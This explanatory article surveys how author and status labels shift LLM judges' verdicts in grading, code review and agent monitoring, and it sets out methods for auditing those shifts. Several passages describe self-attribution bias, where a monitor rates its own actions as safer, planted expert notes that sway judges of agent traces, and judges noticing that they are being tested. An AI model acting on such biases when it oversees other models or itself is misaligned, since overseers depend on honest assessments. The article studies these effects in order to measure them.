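# How authorship and status cues change the verdicts of language model judges

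## What are authorship and status cues, and how do they reach a judge?

Authorship cues are signs of who or what produced a piece of work. Status cues are signs of the standing of the work or its author, such as a rank, a reputation or an endorsement. A byline is an authorship cue, and the word "Professor" in front of it is a status cue. Both matter because developers now use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade answers, label training data, review software and monitor other models. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, rank or approve a piece of work. Its verdict depends partly on the name attached to the work if changing only that name changes the verdict.

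### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest case, a judge is an ordinary model plus a page of instructions. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the judge's prompt as P = (I, Q, R), where I is an instruction, Q a question and R the response to be assessed. For programming tasks, *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) uses nearly the same formula, J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the task, r the response or responses, q the judging instruction and J the verdict. The symbol ⊕ means that the parts are joined into a single sequence of text, so an author's name anywhere in that sequence is part of the judge's input, just as the work is.

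A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks for step-by-step reasoning, followed by a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Developers often add a rubric, a reference answer or a few examples that people have already graded. Besides numerical ratings, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists true/false answers, choices between two candidates and multiple-choice selections as possible outputs.

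The main division is between pointwise and pairwise judging. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, define it by the number of candidates, n, in the expression R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where each C is a candidate and R is now the result. With n = 1 the judging is pointwise: the judge sees one item and usually places it on a scale. With n = 2 it is pairwise, and the judge picks the better item or declares a tie. (Longer lists are possible, and the same logic applies to them.)

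Scoring and pairwise comparison can disagree about the same two answers. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that a judge may give output A a 5 and output B a 4, yet fail to prefer A when it sees them together. Pairwise choices can also be circular, with A over B and B over C but not A over C. A cue affects the two formats differently. It can shift a score by a fraction of a point, which may or may not matter to whoever uses the score. In a forced choice, an equally small shift changes nothing when one answer is plainly better, but reverses the verdict when the two are close. Ye and colleagues consider scoring without a reference answer the more vulnerable format, because without one, surrounding context easily sways the score.

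### Where the verdicts go

Developers train a chatbot partly by showing it which of its answers are better. Human opinions on millions of answers are expensive, so LLM judges supply many of the preference labels. Developers may then use those labels to build a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score used to train another model. An LLM judge can also replace the reward model by scoring responses during training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise judging as central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring as most important where someone needs an absolute number, as in reward modelling and rubric-based grading.

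The second use is code review. Programmers who want to change a shared program usually open a pull request, a page that holds the changed lines, a title, a description and a discussion, and a reviewer approves the change or asks for more work. Models now do some of this reviewing. GitHub, the largest host of such projects, offers a reviewer called Copilot code review and gives a sense of its scale in a post titled *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. By default the tool only leaves comments, which do not count toward the approvals a project requires, but projects can configure it to approve changes. Judges also work at earlier stages, inside systems that write code with little human involvement. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes judges that rank candidate patches before anyone compiles or runs them, and that decide whether to accept a patch for merging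 or ask for a human review.

Scalable oversight is the use of models to help check work that people cannot fully check themselves, because there is too much of it or because it is too hard. A common form is the monitor, a judge that reads the actions of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line) and rates how risky they are. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, note that the same model often does both jobs. A coding agent writes a patch and then reviews its own pull request, or an assistant proposes an action and then decides whether it is safe to carry out. Authorship is therefore an issue in this kind of oversight even when the work carries no author's name.

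### The kinds of cue

The most obvious cue is an explicit source label. *The Silent Judge* (2025), for example, labels one response "Human" and the other "Unknown", then swaps the labels.

A rank or prestige label adds a claim about competence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) includes "Expert" among its labels, alongside "Human", "LLM" and "Unknown". A plain source label can also imply rank. One of Ye and colleagues' examples puts the name GPT-4 on one answer and Llama-7B on the other, which ranks the two sources, at least for a judge whose training text included much about which models are strong. Prestige can attach to the work as well as the author. Another of their examples adds an invented textbook citation, with a page number, to a claim about which of two decimals is larger.

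An endorsement or earlier verdict is about the work rather than its author. Ye and colleagues' example of a majority cue is a line in the instructions stating that 90% of people believe the first answer is better. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that inspect the step-by-step record of an agent's work. It plants notes in which a domain expert or a previous LLM judge asserts that the record contains a failure. Such a note can appear in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), in a final user message, or in the middle of the record.

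A text's position in a conversation is a wordless cue to who wrote it. Chat models process text as a series of turns. User turns hold what a person or program sends in, and assistant turns hold the model's own replies. A patch in a user turn therefore looks like work submitted for review, while the same patch in an assistant turn looks like something the judge just wrote. Khullar and colleagues call this implicit attribution. In explicit attribution, the prompt includes the words "you wrote this".

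The style of a text can also suggest who or what wrote it. An answer that opens with a cheerful summary, breaks into bulleted headings and closes with an offer of further help reads like a chatbot's even when all names have been removed. In code, the stylistic cues include variable names, the density of comments and the way errors are handled. Some models can use such cues to tell their own output from that of others, an ability called self-recognition. Unlike every other cue, style can't be removed without rewriting the work.

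### How cues get in without anyone intending it

Experimenters insert cues on purpose, but in working systems most cues are a by-product of ordinary software practices, and even a well-designed judging prompt may do little about them. The prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and much-copied study, replace model names with neutral ones such as "Assistant A". A later prompt of the same family, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), also includes the instruction "Do not favor certain names of the assistants." Neither precaution addresses names that appear within the material being judged.

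A pull request can easily carry an authorship cue to a judge. Programmers save their changes in units called commits, each with a short message. Velazquez (2026) explains in *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds a line to every commit message naming Claude as co-author and a footer to the body of every pull request stating that Claude Code generated it. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot code review builds the reviewing model's prompt from the code changes and other context, such as the pull request's title and body. If a project uses both products with their default settings, the prompt can therefore include the footer identifying the code as AI-generated. The project's owners may not have considered this. Anthropic provides a setting that changes the attribution text separately for commits and pull requests.

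Cues also appear outside the footer. The description may include an endorsement, such as a note that the head of security has already looked at the change. A review tool that fetches the discussion thread also fetches earlier reviewers' names and opinions. A commit record normally holds its author's name and email address, and the address may reveal the author's employer.

Evaluation logs can reveal authorship in a similar way. When researchers test several models on the same questions, they store each answer with the name of the model that gave it, because they need the name to compute results. A script that pastes the whole record into a judge's prompt therefore includes the name. Zhao and colleagues chose to study visible model names, appeals to authority and majority opinion in code judging because these cues arise naturally in systems built around a judge.

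Chat roles can become an authorship cue when engineers choose a format for convenience or cost. The easiest way to get a model to check its work is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation. This also costs less because the server can reuse stored computation from earlier turns, which Khullar and colleagues list as an advantage of the format. An engineer who chooses it to save money also places the work in an assistant turn. Evaluators often put text the model never produced into an assistant turn too, a technique called prefilling, to see how the model continues.

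Some cues are invisible to the people running the system. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to replay saved conversations. In one part of their setup, reloading the messages inserted hidden formatting tags into the turns that GPT-5.2 had written. The tags appeared only in the raw requests sent to the model's provider. A judge reading those turns would have received the tags along with the text, and the tags marked the turns as different from the rest.

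### Three effects that look alike

Suppose a language model, Model A, writes a ten-line patch for a booking website that gets leap years wrong, and Model A is also the judge.

A label effect is a change in a judge's verdict caused by a stated source when the content is identical. For example, a judge might give a patch 8 under the heading "written by a senior engineer" and, in a fresh conversation, 6 under "written by an AI assistant". The effect can occur whether or not the label is true and whether or not the judge wrote the patch. A change caused by telling the judge "you wrote this patch" is also a label effect, because a statement about the author produced it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) applies the same principle to a pair of summaries. The same LLM wrote both, but one is labeled "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning.

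Model A might also judge its patch without the headings, alongside a patch by Model B that fixes the same bug, passes the same tests and is just as easy to read. If Model A rates its own patch higher, it shows self-preference, which means rating its own output above other output of equal quality. With no label, the cause has to lie in the text. Model A may recognise its own work, or it may give higher marks to familiar phrasing without being able to tell whose it is. Equal quality is a difficult condition to meet, because two different patches are never equal in every respect. Khullar and colleagues also point to harmless reasons for a model to favour its own output: a stronger model may pick its own answer because it is better, and developers build different standards into their models.

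The third effect involves only Model A's patch. In one version, a user pastes it into a new conversation and asks how likely it is to be correct. In the other, Model A has just written the patch in its reply, and the user's next message asks the same question. Neither version names an author. If Model A rates the patch more favourably in the second version, it shows self-attribution bias, which means judging an action more leniently because the conversation presents it as the judge's own. Khullar and colleagues define the bias for risk as well as correctness, so it also covers a monitor that rates an action as less dangerous after taking it.

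Self-attribution bias can be hard to catch because there are two ways to test for it. In on-policy evaluation the model judges what it has just produced, while in off-policy evaluation it judges fixed material from elsewhere. For example, an off-policy tester might place Model B's patch, or a human programmer's, in Model A's assistant turn and ask Model A to rate it. Off-policy tests are convenient because the same examples work for every judge, but they don't reproduce the on-policy situation of a deployed judge reviewing its own work.

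In Ye and colleagues' notation, a label effect comes from changing the words around the response R, self-preference comes from comparing one R with another, and self-attribution bias comes from moving the same R to a different turn. An experiment can mix these effects. If a Claude model gives a higher score to a text labelled "Claude", the cause may be that the label refers to the judge itself, or that the name Claude has a good reputation. If Claude did write the text, its style may also contribute. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this objection to earlier work that used real model names, so they use the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" instead.

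## When is a changed verdict a bias, and how is it measured?

A label effect describes how a judge behaves, but whether it is a bias depends on the judge's task, because an author's name can carry information about the work.

### Authorship as evidence

Suppose two programmers contribute to the same project. The first programmer's patches are right 95% of the time and the second's 80% of the time. A judge reads a patch and notices something odd, such as an unusual way of handling an empty list, which is four times as common in wrong patches as in right ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to apply in odds:

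odds after reading = odds before reading × P(oddity if right) / P(oddity if wrong)

The first programmer's patch starts at odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Multiplying by one quarter gives 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83% that the patch is right. The second programmer's patch starts at 4 to 1 and ends at even odds, or 50%. Even if the two patches were identical, a judge that reported 83% under one name and 50% under the other would have made no mistake. If the project's owner wants as few broken releases as possible, a judge that ignores the names is a worse choice than one that uses them this way.

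The same arithmetic limits how much a name should count. A judge that reported 83% and 20% would be overreacting to the second name. Strong direct evidence should also outweigh the name. If the patch fails a test in a way that is 1,000 times as likely for a wrong patch as for a right one, the probabilities drop to about 2% and 0.4%, and neither patch should be accepted. The calculation also requires a track record on this kind of work, which the words "human" and "AI" don't provide. A judge that marks down AI-written code is in effect guessing the error rates of humans and AI, and its guess may be based on text about much weaker models.

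Researchers disagree about whether a judge is biased if its verdict changes when it reads about authorship. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate 150 conference submissions, changing only the statement of how the authors had used AI. They consider the objection that a reviewer has reason to doubt experiments that an AI agent planned and ran. They answer that doubt should lead to closer scrutiny, but the AI reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. They also ask whether a paper deserves a lower rating because a master's student collected the data.

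This answer works better for some questions than for others. Who ran the experiments is irrelevant to whether a paper is clearly written, but it may well be relevant to whether the reported numbers are true, which a reviewer with only the paper's text can't check directly. Still, nobody gave these reviewers an error rate for AI-run experiments, so if they trusted the numbers less, there was no visible basis for how much less.

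### When using the label is still an error

A judge can be wrong to use an author label even when the label is informative. Teachers can accept that last year's grades have some predictive value and still mark exam scripts without names, because each mark is supposed to describe the script. Likewise, a preference label in a training set is supposed to record which answer is better. If the judge chose an answer because of its stated author, a reward model trained on that choice learns from something that isn't in the answer.

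Labels are also easy to forge, since anyone can type a name into a document. Suppose half the patches carrying the first programmer's name really come from the second. The starting probability for that name is then 87.5%, or 7 to 1, and after the odd reading it is about 64% instead of 83%. A judge that still reports 83% trusts the label too much. Deliberate attackers make matters worse, because they have the most reason to use a trusted name and their patches are wrong on purpose.

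The third problem is double counting. Suppose the judge passes its 83% to a release system that also keeps track records. If the system treats the judge's 4.75 to 1 as fresh evidence about the patch and multiplies it by the author's 19 to 1 again, it gets about 90 to 1, or 99%. That is higher than the 95% it would have given if nobody had read the patch, even though the judge found a warning sign. For the second programmer, the same mistake gives 80%, the same figure as before reading, so the warning sign has no effect. A judge that reports only on the content avoids this and leaves the author's record to whichever step is meant to use it.

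### Running the audit

The test for a label effect is a counterfactual-attribution audit, which keeps the work fixed, changes the stated author and compares the verdicts. The audit can show that a name changed the verdict, and by how much, but deciding whether the change was justified still takes an argument like the one above.

Holding the work fixed means keeping its layout the same as well as its words. Leysen and colleagues replaced only the body of each paper's AI-use section, keeping its place and typeface, and required every substitute to fit the original space so that nothing else on the page moved. They had to drop 10 of the 160 papers they had drawn because of this requirement. Even then, a few papers mentioned AI use elsewhere, and the reviewers noticed the contradiction. Popov (2026) made an even smaller change in *Same Text, Different Filename*, varying only the filenames of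 four of his own plain-text documents, so that a judge saw the same text as "Document_from_Sergey.md" or "Document_from_Chen.md".

The labels should differ only in the source they name. *The Judge Who Never Admits* uses a fixed sentence and changes only the description of the source. In a pairwise audit, each label appears once on each candidate, so that a candidate's quality isn't mistaken for an effect of its label.

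Swapping labels on a text measures the difference between their scores but doesn't show which label moved the score. If a text scores 8 when attributed to an expert and 6 when attributed to an AI, the AI label may have lowered the score, the expert label may have raised it, or both may have had an effect. Scoring the text without a label distinguishes these cases. Leysen and colleagues instead used the statement "No generative AI tools were used in this work" as their baseline. This is reasonable for a venue where every paper must include a statement about AI use, but the statement is also a label, and an unusual one, because none of the 160 real statements they read reported using no AI.

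Removing a label also shortens the prompt, and a judge may react to the presence of any extra note. A placebo note controls for this by matching the real label's length and position while carrying no information about the author, for example "This response was stored in the second project folder." In a later experiment Popov added the filename ending "_v2", which can serve the same purpose. If the placebo shifts scores as much as the word "expert" does, the judge is reacting to the added note rather than to expertise.

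Pairwise judges also need to see the candidates in both orders, because many are biased toward the answer in one position, whether first or second. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones reversed their choices less often when the order changed, but accuracy didn't remove the problem. With two label assignments and two orders, each pair takes four prompts. Each prompt should go into a fresh conversation so the judge can't see its earlier verdicts.

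An audit that finds no bias needs evidence that it could have detected one. Leysen and colleagues included a statement that AI had done all the work, expecting any reviewer that read it to react. A more basic check is whether the judge's scores track quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gave judges answers known to be right or wrong. Without access to the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 on a five-point scale and wrong ones 2.32. This gap is usable, though far smaller than the scale allows.

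Finally, the audit must repeat prompts unchanged. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can return different verdicts on the same input. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and setting it to zero reduces the variation but doesn't guarantee identical output. In Leysen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers given the same paper and the same statement twice gave different ratings in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the reviewer and on whether it wrote a review before giving its rating.

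Popov calculated how many repeats he would need:

N = kσ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / Δ²

Here σ is the spread of scores for the same input, Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and k is a factor that depends on which labels are compared. The two z terms set the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses. In a pilot, σ was 0.536. To detect a difference of 0.1 points between two human names with 90% power and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives about 604 scores per label, or 151 for each of the four documents. Popov collected 152 per document, and the study's judges gave much more consistent scores than the pilot model, so the study could detect even smaller effects.

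Noise can be large enough to leave a result undecided. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) examines models that check information other models have extracted from research literature. It compares the scoring differences linked to identity cues with each checker's variation across repeated runs. The differences clearly exceeded that variation for three of the five extracting models, but not for the other two, Claude and Codex.

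### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor gives a judge the same 100 pairs of answers twice. In one run, the first answer in each pair is labeled "human" and the second "AI". In the other, the labels are swapped.

| Choice when answer 1 is "human" | Choice when answer 2 is "human" | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Answer 1 | 41 |
| Answer 2 | Answer 2 | 41 |
| Answer 1 | Answer 2 | 14 |
| Answer 2 | Answer 1 | 4 |

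The verdict changed in 18 pairs, so the share of flips is 18%. The choice followed the human label in 14 of those pairs and went against it in 4. Answer 1 won 55 times when labelled human and 45 times when labelled AI, a net shift of 10 percentage points. The net shift measures the label's advantage across the whole set, while the share of flips is the chance that a particular verdict will change.

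*The Silent Judge* introduced the term "verdict shift rate" for how much verdicts change when the labels on two candidates are swapped. Its text defines the rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but its tables give the net shift. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of question-answering pairs when that answer was labeled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. The paper reports the difference, 30%, as the shift rate. *The Judge Who Never Admits* has the same mismatch, and some of its shift rates are negative, which a proportion can't be. Because the published rates are net shifts, in which opposite flips cancel out, the share of verdicts that changed could be higher.

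A net shift can hide how much a name affects individual documents, because opposite effects cancel. Popov found that Gemini 4 Argon scored documents "from Chen" on average just 0.05 points lower than the same documents "from Sergey". But the name Chen raised the score of a sample answer to an economics exam question by 0.24 points and lowered the score of a chapter of a popular book by 0.35.

The auditor needs to compare both measures with reruns under unchanged labels. If 12 of the 100 verdicts flip when the auditor repeats the first run, most of the 18 flips would probably have happened without the label change. If only one verdict flips, the label accounts for nearly all of the 18. Random flips go both ways, so they tend to cancel in the net shift, but they seldom cancel exactly in a sample of 100.

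If the labels had no effect, each of the 18 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. *The Silent Judge* also reports a four-point shift towards newer dates for Gemini 2.5 Flash judging short stories. Even in the strongest case for an effect, where exactly four verdicts changed and all four favoured the newer date, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. On 100 pairs, no net shift of five points or fewer can pass this test at the conventional 5% threshold. Neither paper reports reruns under unchanged labels, and both rely on a temperature of zero to keep the judge consistent.

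The second metric from these papers is the cue acknowledgement rate, the share of the judge's written justifications that mention the label. If the verdict shifts a lot but this rate is near zero, someone reading the justifications wouldn't discover the label's influence. In *The Silent Judge* the rate was zero throughout, including for the 30-point shift.

A high acknowledgement rate doesn't show that the label mattered, either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' stated ethnicity in 46% of its justifications on factual questions, but its net verdict shift was only 3 points. With date labels, it mentioned the cue in 57% of justifications and the shift was 32 points. The acknowledgement rate helps show whether people can audit a judge by reading its explanations, but it is close to useless as a measure of bias.

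### Crossing the true source with the stated one

A 2×2 design separates the effect of the label "your own" from that of the work itself by using all four combinations of true and stated source. Chae and colleagues apply it to ten judges. These invented scores show how it works:

| Who really made it | Judge is told "your own" | Judge is told "another model's" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 7.0 | 6.2 |
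| Another model | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Reading along the rows gives the effect of the label, since the work stays the same and only the stated source changes. Reading down the columns gives the difference between the judge's own work and other work under the same label. A regression puts all of this into one equation:

score = β₀ + β_L·label + β_A·actual + β_LA·(label × actual)

The variable "label" is 1 when the judge reads "your own" and 0 otherwise, and "actual" is 1 when the work really is the judge's and 0 otherwise. The intercept β₀ is 6.0, the score of another model's work under a correct label. The label coefficient β_L is 0.5, the true-source coefficient β_A is 0.2, and the interaction β_LA is 0.3, which brings the score to 7.0 when both variables are 1. With this coding, β_L measures the label's effect only on other models' work. If the two variables take the values −½ and +½ instead, β_L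 is the average label effect over both kinds of work, here 0.65. A published coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the variables were coded.

Chae and colleagues' equation also has a term for each judge and each item, to account for generous judges and strong items. To keep differences in quality out of the true-source coefficient, they paired items that the judge had scored almost equally without labels, within 0.25 points overall and one point on each of four criteria. This matching can fail because an item may have scored high by chance the first time. The new scores under labels test the matching, since β_A should be close to zero if the paired items are of equal quality. Comparing them with the unlabelled scores also shows whether the label "your own" raises scores, "another language model" lowers them, or both.

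Where matching isn't practical, other judges' scores can serve as an estimate of quality. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as emotional companions, takes a judge's score for each conversation and subtracts the average score that other judges gave it. It then compares this surplus for chatbots from the judge's own maker with the surplus for chatbots unrelated to any of the judges, a method called difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of the conversation's quality, and the comparison removes the judge's general tendency to score high or low.

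The interaction in the 2×2 design is also a difference-in-differences. In the invented table, the label adds 0.8 to the judge's scores for its own work and 0.5 to its scores for other work, so the interaction is 0.3. The rating scale alone can produce an interaction, so such a number is not enough to show a psychological effect, such as the judge finding the label more convincing when the style fits.

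### How a rating scale creates a false finding

Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 10, and the label "your own" raises the underlying score of every response by exactly one point. Without the label, another model's response averages 6, and the judge's own response averages 9.6 because it gets a 10 in 60% of runs and a 9 in the rest. The label raises the first average to 7. It raises the second only to 10, because the 9s become 10s but the 10s can't go any higher. The measured label effect is 1.0 for the other model's response and 0.4 for the judge's own, so the regression gives an interaction of −0.6 even though the label raised both underlying scores equally.

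The −0.6 in the example is a false interaction caused by what statisticians call censored scores, meaning that every value beyond a limit is recorded as the limit. A researcher could easily misread it as a sign that the judge had already recognised its own style, so the label added little information. More runs would only make the false interaction look more certain.

Whether the limits of a scoring scale hide a label's effect also depends on the effect's direction. Answers near the top of the scale have little room to gain points but can still lose them, while answers near the bottom have little room to lose them. An audit that uses only excellent answers could therefore report that an AI label lowers scores by a full point and that an expert label barely raises them, even if the two effects are equally strong.

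Something similar can happen when a judge avoids one end of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, scored the same conversations with two judges. One judge rarely gave a 0, so the harmless control conversations averaged 1.21 under that judge and 0.29 under the other. Every planned test subtracted a control score from a treatment score, so higher control scores shrank the effects. In one group of 24 tests, 22 were significant under the first judge and 12 under the second, and both Claude models tested showed effects in the opposite direction. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, even though the effect sizes depended on the judge.

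The best protection is to choose work from the middle of the scale. Popov picked documents that he considered "not very good" for this reason, and all 10,944 scores in his first study fell between 2.5 and 6.8 out of 10. With existing data, an auditor can count how many scores are at the limit and repeat the analysis without the items near it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this for judges that see an earlier score before giving their own. On a five-point scale, scores for items away from the top still fell by an average of 0.23, so the ceiling couldn't explain the whole effect.

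A Tobit model can also account for the limits of the scale. It treats a score at the top as "at least this high" and estimates the effect on an underlying scale without limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) uses one for surveys of people. On one question, the treatment raised the share of people giving the highest answer from 3.8% to 10.7%. The ordinary estimate of the effect was 0.49 standard deviations, and the Tobit estimate was 0.53. The correction is small because few answers were at the limit. It would matter far more for a judge that gives most answers a 9 or 10, but it would then depend heavily on the Tobit model's assumptions about scores beyond the limit.

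Another approach treats ratings as ordered categories with no fixed distance between them. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) defines an effect as the change in the probability of each category, or of reaching a given category or higher. This suits many LLM judges. Popov notes that three values made up 76% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores. An average bias of a tenth of a point therefore meant that the model chose one common score slightly more often than another. A result such as "the label raises the chance of a score of 8 or more from 30% to 36%" is also easier to act on than a shift in the mean.

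Approval rates have the same problem, since they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a label raises approval from 50% to 60% for mediocre patches and from 90% to 95% for good ones. In percentage points, the effect is twice as large for the mediocre patches. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of approval, the effect is larger for the good patches (0.75 versus 0.41). Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, call difference-in-differences problematic for limited outcomes and recommend models built for such outcomes, including logit models, which work in log-odds.

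No scale is right for every purpose, so an interaction is more convincing if it has the same sign on several. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) gives an example from outside judging. Accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on benchmark items and from 57% to 66% on real data. The benchmark gain was larger in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of the initial errors. But the gain on real data was about 80% smaller on the first two scales and about 60% smaller on the third.

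### When the audit moves the verdict

The way an audit asks its question can affect verdicts as much as the label it tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage, varying the names to signal race and gender. These are cues about applicants rather than authors, but the method is the same. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 rank positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The data show that the order effect was at least comparable to the demographic effect, but don't establish that it was larger.

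Vohra and Ravikiran added a subsample to check whether the wording of the instructions affected their results, but in it the two groups of names appeared on different applications. This broke the audit's first rule, that content must be held fixed. Rephrasing the instructions seemed to reverse the difference between Black and white applicants, with an apparent effect of −0.32. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01.

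Other parts of a prompt, such as graded examples, can matter more. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that results varied more between random sets of examples than between any of the conditions it compared, and it recommends averaging over at least four sets. An audit that uses one set for all its prompts may be measuring a peculiarity of that set.

How a document reaches the judge can reverse the effect of a label. In a small side test, Popov gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 one document with and without "Claude" in the filename. When he sent the text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the label raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When another Claude model passed the same text to the judge, the label made almost no difference (5.57 and 5.58). When the judge opened an uploaded file, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. The test used one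 document and one judge, so it is weak evidence about Claude, but it is a good reason to audit a judge inside the system that will use it.

The measured effect also depends on how the judge's output is converted into a score. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, and counted how many accepted papers would be rejected after a change to their AI-use statement, beyond those lost by reviewing again. One of their reviewers, a model called Jev, gives a probability for each rating level. If the conference used the most likely level, a statement that an AI agent had run the research raised the rejection rate among Jev's accepted papers by 13 percentage points more than re-reviewing alone. If it used the probability-weighted average from the same reviews, the figure was 77 points. The average takes many more values, so even a slight drop moves a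 paper below its close competitors.

Judges may also notice that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names, the models ranked them as equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show any special care about race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) still uses identical copies, or "clones", to check whether judges invent a preference where none is possible. But a judge that rates identical answers as tied might still favour a label when two answers differ and the choice is hard.

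To disguise their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and balanced them so that every group appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. Only 2% of the models' open-ended answers then mentioned a bias test. With a multiple-choice question the figure was 70%, but it was 74% for control sets with no demographic contrast, so the options themselves evidently prompted that answer. They also planted known disparities to test what the audit could detect. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. A null result from such an audit therefore rules out large effects but not small ones.

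Statistical checks can miss faults in the texts being judged. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a study in Turkish and English in which one judge's accuracy appeared to fall by 32 percentage points between languages. The result held when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a controlled experiment seemed to confirm it. But a length setting had cut one model's wrong answers down to a few words. The researchers found this only by reading the answers, and the effect disappeared when they corrected the setting. Swapping labels on a single text offers some protection against such faults, since a damaged text is equally damaged under both labels. Comparing a judge's own work with other models' work does not, because the texts themselves differ.

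## Do the labels human, AI and expert change verdicts?

The labels change verdicts in most experiments, usually in favor of the text labeled human. The gain ranges from less than one point on a 100-point scale for judges rating political statements to 45 percentage points for one judge choosing between short stories.

### Choosing between two labelled texts

*The Silent Judge* and its 2026 successor, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, use the same two tasks, each with 100 pairs of texts. In both tasks, the judge picks the better text in each pair. One task uses answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations that people posted on Reddit, and the other uses short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. A sentence after the texts attributes each one to a human author, a human expert in the field, an LLM or an unknown source. These attributions are all invented.

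The table shows the net shift in choices towards the human label, in percentage points, when the labels "human" and "LLM" changed places.

| Judge | Explanations | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 paper | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 paper | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, 2026 paper | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2026 paper | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B, 2026 paper | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B, 2026 paper | 7 | 25 |

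The verdicts of two more judges in the 2026 paper shifted substantially on stories, by 25 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 45 for Gemma 3 27B.

The gender labels in the 2026 paper give a rough idea of how much of this could be noise. "Male" and "female" moved verdicts by up to 6 points one way and 4 points the other, with no consistent direction. The shifts on explanations are hardly larger, and none would be convincing alone, but they all favour the human label, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Most of the shifts on stories are large enough that noise is an unlikely explanation even for each one alone.

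Both papers summarise their results by ranking "expert" first, followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown". The evidence for placing "expert" first comes from a single judge and task. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 62% of pairs when it was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown", and in 44% when the labels were swapped. The shift was 18 points, compared with 7 for "human" against "unknown". Neither paper reports a direct comparison of "expert" and "human". The later paper repeats the same two figures and reports no results for the expert label with any other judge.

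The lower ranks are also less consistent than the summary suggests. With stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured "human" over "LLM" by 22 points but over "unknown" by only 6. If each label added a fixed amount of appeal, the gap over "unknown" would be the larger one, since "unknown" ranks last.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) gave people and models the same test. They took 30 passages, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They then had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles. Evaluators saw Queneau's text and GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the named style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw reversed labels, with GPT-4's text under Queneau's name. In a second study, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, comparing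 each with Queneau's. The table shows how often evaluators chose the AI-written text.

| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, texts by GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

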